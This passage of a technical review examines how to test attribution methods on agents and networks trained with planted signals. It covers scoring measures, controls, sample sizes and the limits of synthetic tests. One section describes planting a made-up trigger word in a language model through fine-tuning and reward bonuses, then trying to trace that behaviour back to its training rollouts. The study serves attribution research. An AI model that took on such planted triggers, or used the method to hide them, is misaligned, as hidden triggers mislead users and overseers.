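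These averages have to ignore the sign of each shift. Beechey and colleagues prove that with conditional masking, a feature's signed action scores always average to zero over the observations that the agent visits. Each score measures a departure from the average probability of the action, and the departures cancel. Return scores don't have this property, so comparing signed averages would show the two methods disagreeing about every feature that matters to the return.

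### Actions that the environment corrects

An agent can change its action without changing what happens. If a robot's motor has a maximum torque, all commands above that maximum have the same effect. A feature that only raises commands already above the maximum influences the policy but can't affect the return.

More often, a mistake lowers the return only slightly. In the five-square gridworld whose global scores appeared earlier, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and loses one step. At one of its starting squares, the agent should go east, but without its coordinates it often walks north into the wall. Beechey and colleagues report the following probabilities and returns.

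| Visible coordinates | Probability of going east | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 |
| x | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

The Shapley values for going east are 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y, a ratio of about eight to one. For the return they are 4 and 2, a ratio of two to one. If the agent goes east with probability p, it wastes 1/p − 1 steps on average, since it faces the same decision again after each failure. Raising p from 1/7 to 1/3 therefore saves four steps, while the larger increase from 1/3 to 1 saves only two.

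Some mistakes can also reduce the return much more than others within the same task. In the taxi simulation, an ordinary step subtracts 1 from the return, but trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place subtracts another 10. In one state where the taxi has to drive south to its passenger, its x and y coordinates contribute about equally to the choice of south, but x contributes more to the return.

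In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported the opposite, with y contributing more to the return than x. They explained that without y, the taxi was more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place. In 2025, they wrote that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, so they had given a plausible explanation for the wrong scores. The swap would have been obvious in a corpus where one coordinate was a planted signal and the other a decoy.

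### Small mistakes that end the episode

In some tasks, even a slight change in actions loses most of the return. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps. If hiding one feature gives it a 1% chance of falling at every step, it survives for about 100 steps on average. If hiding another gives it a 10% chance, it survives for about 10. The second feature affects the actions ten times as much, but the robot loses 90% of its return without the first and 99% without the second, so the two would look almost equally important on a graph of lost return.

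Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well action scores predict lost return in six simulated control tasks. One was to land a spacecraft, and the others were to make robots of various shapes move forward quickly. The agents observed between 8 and 27 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and chose several engine thrusts or joint torques at once. The researchers combined the SHAP scores into one importance for each feature j:

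FIⱼ = (1/A) Σᵢ mean(|φⱼᵢ|) / σᵢ

A is the number of thrusts or torques, φⱼᵢ is the SHAP score of feature j for the i-th thrust or torque, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that thrust or torque. The average is over 1,000 observations sampled from ten episodes. Engelhardt and colleagues then fixed one feature at a time at its average value, ran the trained agent for 100 episodes and recorded the mean return. If the two methods agreed, fixing a more important feature would result in a lower return, so the correlation between importance and return would be close to −1.

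| Task | Features | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

Importance predicted the return well in Swimmer, where it explained 83% of the variance, but it explained 28% in HalfCheetah and almost none in Hopper. These estimates are rough because each feature supplies only one data point. With eight features, a correlation of −0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.97.

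The return of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, collapsed by almost the same amount whichever feature Engelhardt and colleagues hid. When the losses are nearly equal, no ranking of the features can correlate well with them, so the result doesn't show that the SHAP scores were wrong. They also trained new Hopper agents that each lacked one feature from the start. Most of these earned about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. An agent trained without one of the features can therefore usually do the task fairly well, but the original policy failed when any one of them was hidden.

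In the other tasks, hiding a feature with low importance sometimes made the robot fall, for example leaving the ant on its back. Engelhardt and colleagues speculate that such surprises are more likely in unstable tasks than in stable ones such as Swimmer. This fits the results for Swimmer and Hopper, but not the order of the whole table. Walker2d can end its episode early by falling over, which HalfCheetah can't, yet Walker2d had the stronger correlation.

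In another exception, the Swimmer agent did either very well or very badly without the angle of its front tip. The agent has to move its rear joint to the side opposite the tip, but at the end of each swing the tip's speed is zero whichever side it is on, so the agent has to guess. A wrong guess stops the robot. The mean return lies between these two outcomes and isn't typical of either.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the two methods hid features, rather than from the difference between actions and returns. SHAP hid many combinations of features and replaced them with draws from recorded observations, while the test of return hid one feature at a time and replaced it with a fixed average. Testing combinations matters because hiding several features together often ruined the agent's performance even when hiding each alone had done little harm. Sampling error in the SHAP scores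 is a less likely cause, because the scores barely changed once SHAP used more than a handful of recorded observations.

### Agreement without a known answer

Two attribution methods may agree about an agent trained on real data and still both be misleading. In *AlphaZeroBeta*, Belyakov (2026) trained an agent to trade shares so that its profits would not depend on whether the market rose or fell. The agent observed prices, company accounts, economic indicators and investor sentiment. Belyakov tested it on seven stock indices from 2014 to 2024 and used only historical data, so there is no known generating rule for checking which inputs were useful.

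Suppose that someone used integrated gradients to explain the size of this agent's holdings and input permutation to explain its profits, and that both methods ranked the company accounts first. This would not by itself show that the accounts help the agent choose good shares.

Trading costs could produce the same agreement. The agent pays for every change in its holdings, and company accounts normally change only a few times a year. Shuffling the accounts across days would make them change daily. If the holdings responded to the accounts at all, the agent would trade much more and lose money on costs, even if the accounts predicted nothing. Integrated gradients would credit the accounts because the holdings respond to them, and permutation would credit them because shuffling made that response expensive. Shuffling whole quarters instead of days would remove most of the extra trading.

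Belyakov also compared the agent's profits with those of standard investment strategies. In all six markets examined, the agent did better when momentum strategies, which buy recent winners, did well. This doesn't show which inputs the agent used, because many of them come from recent prices and any of those could have led it to buy recent winners.

In a synthetic market, the experimenter could make the accounts useless by design and train an agent that still responds to them. Credit from integrated gradients would then be correct. Credit from daily permutation would correctly measure the loss caused by that shuffling, but it would not be evidence that the accounts were informative.

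### Which answer describes what the policy relies on?

The argument for measuring reliance by actions is that actions are what a policy produces. Suppose the four-bit environment changed so that, when S = 1, the policy earned +1 for going left if T = 0 or right if T = 1, and lost 1 for going the wrong way. The existing policy would still average 2.5, but hiding T would now lower that average by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. The same network would use T in the same way, but if reliance were defined as lost return, the policy would have begun to rely on T.

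Actions also matter to people whose interests the reward leaves out. A lending agent might use an applicant's postcode to choose between two loans that are equally profitable for the bank, but one of which is worse for the applicant. The postcode would have a return score of zero, but a regulator would want to know that the agent used it.

The argument for measuring effects on return is that they show which influences matter for the agent's performance. Testing only whether actions depend on a feature may produce a long list of trivial dependencies. The importance of a 0.05 shift in an action probability depends on the situation, as in the examples of the tarmac and the falling robot. Someone deciding which of a car's sensors needs a backup should look at the return, provided that the reward captures what they care about.

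The case for using action scores to measure what the policy relies on is stronger, because a return score can change when the policy doesn't. But the size of an action score is hard to interpret alone, which is a good reason to report both. Using both also helps identify why they disagree.

| Action score | Return score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Whether the actions are equally good, or the environment corrects them |
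| Low on average | High | Whether a few decisions settle the episode, or small mistakes end it |
| Zero at every possible observation | Clearly not zero | The method, since a feature that never affects the actions can't affect the return |

The last row assumes marginal masking, and the observations checked must include those that only the partly blind agent reaches.

### What to specify before the test

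To tell a faulty method from one that answers a different question, the experimenter has to write down the correct answer for each question before seeing any scores. This requires several choices:

- The output to explain, such as the probability of one action, the return or the value estimate.
- The masking rule, which should be the same for both methods if the aim is to compare actions with returns.
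- The observations to score, and whether to hide the feature at one of them or throughout the episode.
- The way to combine scores from different decisions, such as the average absolute score or the largest.

The corpus also needs features whose correct scores differ between columns of the opening table. S and D aren't enough, because S scores above zero and D scores zero in every column. If a test of action scores checked only those two features, a method that explained the value estimate instead would pass. Including T and L would reveal the error.

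Suppose a software package is meant to explain an agent's actions and returns scores of 0.5, 0, 2 and 0 for S, T, L and D. These are wrong as action scores, since T should have a positive score and L should have a score of zero. They exactly match the scores for the value estimate, so the package is probably explaining the wrong output of the network. If another package gives T an action score of 0.375 and a return score of zero, both scores are correct.

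## Scoring a test: measures, controls and sample size

After writing down the correct answers for a planted test, the experimenter has to decide how close an attribution method must come to them, what else could explain a good result, and how many agents and episodes to test.

### Four scores and what each misses

The simplest score is the rank of the planted signal, with 1 for the feature that gets the most credit. Precision among the top k is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the policy really uses. The decoy share is the fraction of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to unused features:

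decoy share = Σ_{unused i} |φᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |φᵢ|

The fourth score is the rank correlation (Spearman's) between the attributions and the measured effects of changing each feature.

The table applies all four to the four-bit agent's choice of going right at S = T = L = D = 1. The correct Shapley values under marginal masking are 0.375 for S and T and 0 for L and D. The other rows are invented outputs from faulty methods. The measured effects are the changes in probability when each bit flips, which are 1 for S and T and 0 for L and D.

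| Scores of S, T, L, D | Rank of S | Precision in the top 2 | Share on L and D | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375, 0.375, 0, 0 (correct) | 1 (tied) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.22, 0.21, 0.16, 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.75, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.58 |

S ranks first in every row, so its rank reveals none of these faults. Precision does not reflect the 43% of credit that goes to unused features in the third row, and the decoy share does not reflect T getting no credit in the last row. None of the four measures is much affected by the badly wrong sizes in the second row. Where exact values are available, the experimenter should therefore also report the error for each feature.

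If a test measures only the decoy share, a method that gives every feature a score of zero looks perfect, because it also gives the decoy zero. Yang and Kim (2019) point this out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

### The scores on a tabular benchmark

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied three of these scores to five attribution methods. Each synthetic dataset had 20 features and three classes. In the simplest dataset, five features determined the class through a linear formula and the other 15 were noise. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters each gradient through the directions in which gradients are typically large across the training data. The table gives averages over four seeds, each with a new dataset and network. The last row gives the values expected from random attributions.

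| Method | Rank correlation | Precision in the top 5 | Share on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

LIME has the best precision, but its lead over AGOP-IxG is well within the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.051 and 0.040). LIME also puts more than twice as much credit on noise as AGOP-IxG does, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds.

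A rank correlation of 0.707 is close to the highest value a method can realistically reach, which is about 0.76. The answer key gives all 15 noise features a score of zero, but a method that works with decimals will almost never score them exactly equally, and this lowers the correlation even if the method ranks the five real features perfectly and above the noise. On a second, nonlinear dataset, the formula for each class uses only two or three features. If the answer key covers only the predicted class, as it does in the linear case, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.52 to 0.62, and the best method's 0.516 is close to that. Experimenters should calculate the chance level and the highest attainable value of each score before they interpret any results.

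The answer key's more serious weakness is that it comes from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. Katakam excluded misclassified examples, but the network may still have used the wrong features on the rest. On the two nonlinear datasets, the networks fitted every training label even though Katakam had added random noise to the class scores that determined the labels. They must have memorised some examples, possibly with the help of the noise features. Some of the credit given to those features could then be correct, and a filter that removed it would make the attribution less faithful to the network. Changing the noise features and rerunning the network would show whether its output depends on them.

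### When perturbation scores and known locations disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether deletion tests, the usual substitute on natural data when the correct attributions are unknown, agree with a known answer. They generated 150-step time series, each containing noise and one pattern, such as a pulse or sine wave, at a random position. The two classes had the same pattern but differed in its height or length. They used eight datasets, two kinds of network and three attribution methods.

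Their perturbation score is the difference between two falls in the network's confidence, one from replacing the highest-scoring time steps first and one from replacing the lowest-scoring first. Their location score is the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the pattern, corrected for chance:

(area − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of time steps that the pattern covers. The correction matters because random scores would average 0.2 for a pattern covering 20% of the series and 0.4 for one covering 40%.

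The location score was higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The perturbation score was higher for the other class in six of them. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.29.

Baer and colleagues conclude that perturbation scores may not show whether an attribution has found the right features. But neither the perturbation score nor the location score can be used to check the other, because a correct attribution could do badly on either. A network can recognise a raised stretch of the series from its two edges, and a correct attribution would then leave out the middle and get a lower location score. The perturbation score may reflect how the networks handle unfamiliar inputs. Every training series contained the pattern, so a series without it belonged to neither class. If a network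 happens to favour one class for such a series, deleting the pattern will barely lower its confidence in that class, however good the attribution is.

### Scores match the intervention they were built for

The measured effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows a map of the neurons in a fruit fly's visual system. It has 604 types of connection, few enough to disable each in turn and measure the effect on the network's response to a moving pattern. Dhawan did this in ten trained copies, either by cutting the connection or by replacing its signal with an average recorded on other stimuli.

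Edge attribution patching estimates these effects from gradients without disabling anything. Its formula has a version for each intervention, and the table shows how well each version predicted the measurements. AUROC is the probability that a random connection from the 20 most important scores higher than a random one from the rest.

| Formula written for | Effects measured by | Rank correlation | AUROC | Precision in the top 20 |
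|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Cutting | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Cutting | Replacing with an average | 0.190 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Replacing with an average | Replacing with an average | 0.884 | 0.970 | 0.655 |

The rank correlations are for one behaviour, and the other two columns average over two behaviours. When the formula and the measurement did not match, the rank correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.190, but the AUROC hardly changed. The correlation was also lower among the connections with the largest measured effects, at 0.132 with the mismatched formula and 0.783 with the matching one, so tiny effects whose order hardly matters don't explain the whole drop.

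The replacement must also contain no information about what it replaces. When Dhawan replaced connections with their averages on the same stimulus, a search found sets with a median of 4.5 connections that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those sets contained any path from a light receptor to the output, so the replacement values must have supplied information about the stimulus. The same problem would arise with an agent if S stayed fixed throughout an episode and the experimenter replaced it with its average over that episode.

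Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a similar dependence in game-playing agents. They hid the whole screen, uncovered pixels in order of saliency, and recorded how quickly the agent's value estimate recovered. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.53 for a random map. When the hidden pixels had random values, it scored 0.54, worse than a random map's 0.85. Switching the method's patches to grey raised its score on random values to 2.98 but lowered its score on black to about that of a random map. In a planted test, researchers should use one masking rule for both the attribution and the measured effects, or state that they are testing whether scores carry over from one rule to another.

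### Random weights

A method can find the planted signal for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned, such as the signal's brightness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a control for this, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new attribution maps with the original. If the maps stay the same, they can't reflect what the network learned.

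Plain gradients and GradCAM changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the comparison included signs. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, because the formula multiplies by the input, which preserves the outline of the object.

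This control is useful for rejecting a method but not for ranking the methods that pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect result, since two independent noise maps are unrelated. It also shows that randomising one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, can leave the network's outputs largely the same, in which case a correct map should also stay largely the same. Sarpong and Commey likewise call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

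Methods that rely on sampling give slightly different scores each time, so *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) computes the scores twice on the unchanged network to measure how much they vary from sampling alone. When the test allows for this variation, methods based on removing features reliably pass.

 

Huber and colleagues ran this control on agents for four Atari games. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues responded only weakly to randomising the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the choice of action. It responded much more strongly when Huber and colleagues changed its formula to use only the chosen action instead of all actions.

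For the four-bit agent, the experimenter should repeat the control on many random networks. S should rank first in about a quarter of them by chance. If a method ranks S first in nearly all of them, its success on the trained agent is not evidence that it works.

### Retraining with a scrambled signal

A network with random weights can't do the task, so a better comparison is often an agent that learned the task without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Integrated gradients still outlined the digits for these networks, although the signs of the scores changed.

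For an agent, the experimenter can keep the rewards unchanged and show a coin flip in place of S during training. The best agent trained this way follows D and earns 2.4, so a correct method should credit D instead of S. Scrambling D as well would be a mistake in this corpus, because the best agent would then always hold and no feature would affect its actions.

### Trivial baselines

A baseline that ignores the agent shows how much of a method's success is possible without any information about the agent. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, closely resembled some saliency maps. For a planted test, suitable baselines include random scores, each feature's distance from its average, and each feature's correlation with the return in the corpus. In the four-bit corpus, the correlation baseline ranks L first.

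On one of the measures that Huber and colleagues used, random maps averaged higher than every method in two of the four games. In *Frostbite*, for example, random maps averaged 0.40 and the best method averaged 0.38. The standard deviations were about 1.2, so the measure did not separate the methods from chance, and the result does not show that random maps are better.

### Graded signals

An attribution method should give a signal more credit in an agent to which it matters more. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into photographs from ten scene classes. In one network's training data, dogs appeared in every picture of one class and in no others, so a dog identified the class. In the other networks' data, dogs appeared in two to ten classes, and a dog was less informative the more classes contained dogs. Yang and Kim expected the credit for the dog to decline accordingly.

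In the paper's own measurements, the effect of removing the dog drops abruptly, not steadily, as dogs appear in more classes. For pictures of a bamboo forest, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. Attributions that followed the network exactly would show the same sharp drop, so the experimenter should compare attributions with the measured effects rather than the intended grades.

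The grading must also suit the question. Suppose moving still gains 1 or loses 1 in the four-bit task, but S predicts the outcome correctly only with probability q. The best policy follows S for any q above one half, so its action scores stay the same. Its return score for S under marginal masking is 0.5 × (2q − 1), which falls from 0.5 at q = 1 to 0.25 at q = 0.75. A series of agents with different values of q therefore tests outcome-based methods. To vary the action scores, the experimenter could make S matter in only some observations.

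### Swapping the signal and the decoy

Yang and Kim also made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then subtracted the object's credit in the second network from its credit in the first. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to chance but didn't reduce the second's. Since both networks see the same object in the same image, its brightness and position cannot explain a difference in credit. A method that always returns zero gets a difference of zero, so it no longer looks perfect.

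*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a similar swap, with one network trained to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same image. Guided backpropagation passed this test despite failing the earlier control, which suggests that the choice of task contributed to that failure.

The swap for the four-bit agent requires training a second agent whose reward depends on D, with S as the copy that matches D 90% of the time. If a method favours S in both agents, its scores reflect something about S other than whether the agents use it.

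### A planted behaviour traced to its training data

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows why these controls matter. It tested whether gradients can identify the training examples that taught a language model a behaviour. It studied attribution to training data rather than input features, but used a planted cause in much the same way.

Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association. Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some responses that contained "QZXBT" earned a bonus. These rewarded responses were the ones an attribution method should identify. In an earlier, similar experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random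 responses did not reduce it.

Several methods ranked the responses by how well the gradient of their training step matched the gradient for producing "QZXBT". A control ranked them by the size of the training step's gradient alone. The table shows the precision of each ranking for three training seeds.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that targets the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
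| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. This happened because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps in which the model did learn, every method and a random ranking scored within about 0.03 of chance. All the responses in a step shared one gradient, which limited precision on those steps to at most 0.55 to 0.58, against a chance level of 0.43 to 0.47.

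Nautiyal then sampled new responses from a saved version of each model and computed a gradient for each response. Between 82 and 93% of these responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual, and the model's average log-probability for the words of a response identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After adjusting for this, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Gradient direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

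On all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves aligned with a target gradient taken from real responses (cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295). It did not align with a target made by putting the word at the start of a reply. An earlier version of the software had kept only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which excluded the parameters for the planted word, so no method could have found the word. A similar mistake with a game-playing agent would be to plant a pixel that disappears when the software shrinks the screen image.

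In this experiment, comparing the method only with chance would have made a failed method look like a success. The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, so it does not show that gradients can never trace a behaviour to its source.

### How many agents

Testing a method on several decisions by one agent shows how well it works on that agent. To learn how often it works on agents trained in the same way, the experimenter needs to test several independently trained agents. Dhawan searched 50 trained copies of the fly network for small sets of cell types that preserved its motion tuning. The search succeeded in 25 of them, so testing only one copy could easily have suggested either that the search works or that it doesn't.

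Suppose that a method passes on all n agents tested. If its true pass rate is p, the probability of this is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Agents tested | Passes | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 59 | 0.95 |

A method that passes on all five agents could still fail on almost half of all such agents. Extra decisions or episodes from the same five agents would not raise the lower bound on its pass rate.

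### How many episodes

Return scores also need enough episodes for each agent. Suppose that hiding a feature lowers the mean return by δ and that returns have a standard deviation σ with and without the feature. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

episodes in each condition. For δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, this is about 6,300, or 12,600 in total. Halving the loss to be detected quadruples the number.

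Pairing the episodes, by using the same starting states and random numbers with and without the feature, can reduce this greatly. If the two returns in a pair have a correlation ρ, the number of pairs is

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With ρ = 0.9, about 630 pairs are enough, because luck that affects both runs cancels out. Pairing reduces the sample size even more for the four-bit agent. Detecting the loss of 0.5 when a coin flip replaces S takes about 275 unpaired episodes per condition. About eight pairs would be enough, because L cancels completely, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few. Pairing helps less in long episodes if the two runs soon reach different states.

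A decoy needs a different calculation. The experimenter should choose the largest change that would be negligible and show that the confidence interval excludes any larger change in either direction. If that limit is 0.05, the standard deviation is 1 and the true effect is zero, the experimenter needs about 6,900 unpaired episodes per condition for an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level.

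### A protocol from corpus to verdict

1. Choose the output to explain, the masking rule, the observations to score and the way to combine them. Decide what counts as a pass for one agent and what pass rate would be good enough.
2. Write a generating rule with a planted signal, a decoy, and features whose correct scores differ between actions and returns. Make sure that observations in which the signal and the decoy disagree are common enough for the agent to learn from.
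3. Calculate the highest return possible without the signal, and the chance level and highest attainable value of each score.
4. Train at least 20 agents from different seeds. Train further agents with the signal scrambled, with its strength graded, and with the signal and decoy swapped.
5. Confirm that each agent's return exceeds the ceiling and that changing the decoy leaves its action probabilities unchanged. Exclude or relabel agents that fail before looking at any attributions, and report how many there were.
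6. Measure the effect of hiding each feature, using the chosen masking rule and paired episodes for returns.
7. Run the attribution method twice on each agent to measure its sampling noise, then run it on networks with random weights.
8. Report the rank of the signal, precision, decoy share, rank correlation and error for each feature, next to the same scores for the trivial baselines.
9. Count the agents on which the method passes and calculate the lower bound on its pass rate.
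10. Accept the method only if that bound reaches the rate chosen at the start, the method beats every trivial baseline, and its scores change as they should in the control agents. State the verdict for the exact settings tested.

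## What a result on synthetic data says about real agents

People test attribution methods on synthetic corpora so that they can use them on agents whose workings nobody knows. Suppose that a method has found the planted signal in 20 agents out of 20. To conclude that it will also find what an agent trained on real data uses, one has to assume that:

- the features the real agent uses resemble the planted signal
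- the real agent's network resembles the networks in the test
- the two kinds of agent went through similar training
- a person who doesn't know which feature to look for can use the method as well as the experimenter, who did know

The test itself supports none of these assumptions, so each needs separate evidence.

### Features, networks and training

Planted features are likely to differ from real ones because a planted signal must have no substitute, since otherwise a high return wouldn't prove that the agent uses it. Features in real data usually have substitutes. A company's troubles, for example, appear in its accounts, its share price and the news. A method that handles a lone signal well can do badly when features overlap or work only in combination, as gradient times input did with the words that Bastings and colleagues planted. An experimenter can plant harder signals, such as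 faint or duplicated ones, but can't cover everything a real agent might use.

The assumption about the network is easier to meet, because researchers can use a synthetic corpus to train a network of the same design and size as the real agent's. The match matters, since the gradient score that found those planted words almost perfectly in BERT was much less reliable in the LSTM. The hand-built network in *AttributionLab* is an extreme mismatch; its mechanism is fully known but unlike a trained network's. A large agent also has habits from earlier training on other data, and the corpus's generating rule doesn't describe those habits.

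Training can change how well an attribution method works even when the network's design stays the same. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli on this point. Gradients did not indicate the features that networks trained in the usual way relied on, but they did for networks trained on inputs deliberately altered to fool them. Testing a method on one kind of network could therefore mislead us about how well it works on the other. The length of training matters too, as the barely trained policies in Xin's audit showed.

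### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A method that works on real agents should easily find an easy planted signal, but so will many methods that fail on real agents. Failing an easy test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose that methods that work on real agents pass 95% of the time, methods that don't work pass 60% of the time, and a given method is initially equally likely to be either kind. A pass raises the probability that the method works from 50% to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3) = 61%, while a failure lowers it to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.2) = 11%. These rates are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever most bad methods can pass.

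This reasoning holds only if the planted case is easier for the method in every respect that matters, which may not be true. A gradient method can fail because a strong planted signal pushes the probability of the agent's action so close to 1 that the gradient vanishes, yet the same method might work on a real agent whose action probabilities are less extreme. A failure can also come from an input that takes only whole numbers, like the joystick in *Space Invaders*, from an unsuitable baseline, or from an answer key that requires too much, like the one for photographs with a dimmed centre.

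Before rejecting a method, an experimenter should find out why it failed. If the cause is a particular setting, the failure counts against the method only at that setting. If the cause is also present in real agents, as correlated inputs are, the failure is strong evidence against using the method on them.

### Planting a signal in real data

Researchers can also bring the test closer to its application by adding a planted signal to real data. Adebayo and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, which a network had to sort by the age group of the bones, knee X-rays, which it had to grade for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

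They then checked that each network used the signal. For a signal tied to class j, their "spurious score" is

P( the network predicts j once the signal is added | it did not predict j before )

This is an intervention on the input, so it doesn't depend on any attribution method. A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

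The images and the task are real, which makes the assumption about features more plausible for everything except the signal. However, the correct attribution is known only for the signal. If a method gives 60% of its credit to the tag and 40% to the bones, nobody knows whether the 40% is right. The design also favours extreme cases, since a cue that changes more than 85% of predictions is much stronger than most accidental cues. A normal network may still respond to the tag, because the spurious score misses any effect too small to change the prediction. Pasting a signal over part of an image can also hide real information.

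For agents, the main limitation of testing with planted signals is the need for retraining. Fine-tuning a copy of a deployed agent on data with a planted cue lets an experimenter test how well the method works on the copy. The copy is closer to the deployed agent than a small network trained from scratch would be, but it is still a different network, with a learned response to the cue that the original may lack.

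### A tester who does not know where to look

In an ordinary planted test, the experimenter examines inputs that contain the signal, explains the output that the signal affects, and measures how much credit the method gives to the signal. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a practitioner who wants to confirm a suspicion must also choose the right input and output. Someone with no suspicion may never examine a suitable input. If a cue appears in one episode in 200, a person who looks at 20 random episodes has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

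The study compared attribution maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A good method should score high for networks that rely on the tag and low for normal networks.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
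|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps look similar for normal networks and networks that rely on the tag, so all four methods would seem to find the tag if they were tested only on networks that rely on it. For dogs, the gradient map is even closer to the ideal map when the network is normal. Normal networks may respond slightly to the tag, so some of the credit their maps give it could be correct, but that can hardly explain why the differences are so small. For networks that relied on the blurred background, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, so the methods did badly even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

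Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images that contained no signal, to imitate a tester who doesn't suspect one. If the maps looked the same, they could not alert the tester to the signal. For hands and the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The low figures don't support this conclusion on their own, because they mean that the maps did differ. The maps might differ just as much between two normal networks trained from different seeds, so the figures are hard to interpret without that comparison.

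The user study is more direct. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

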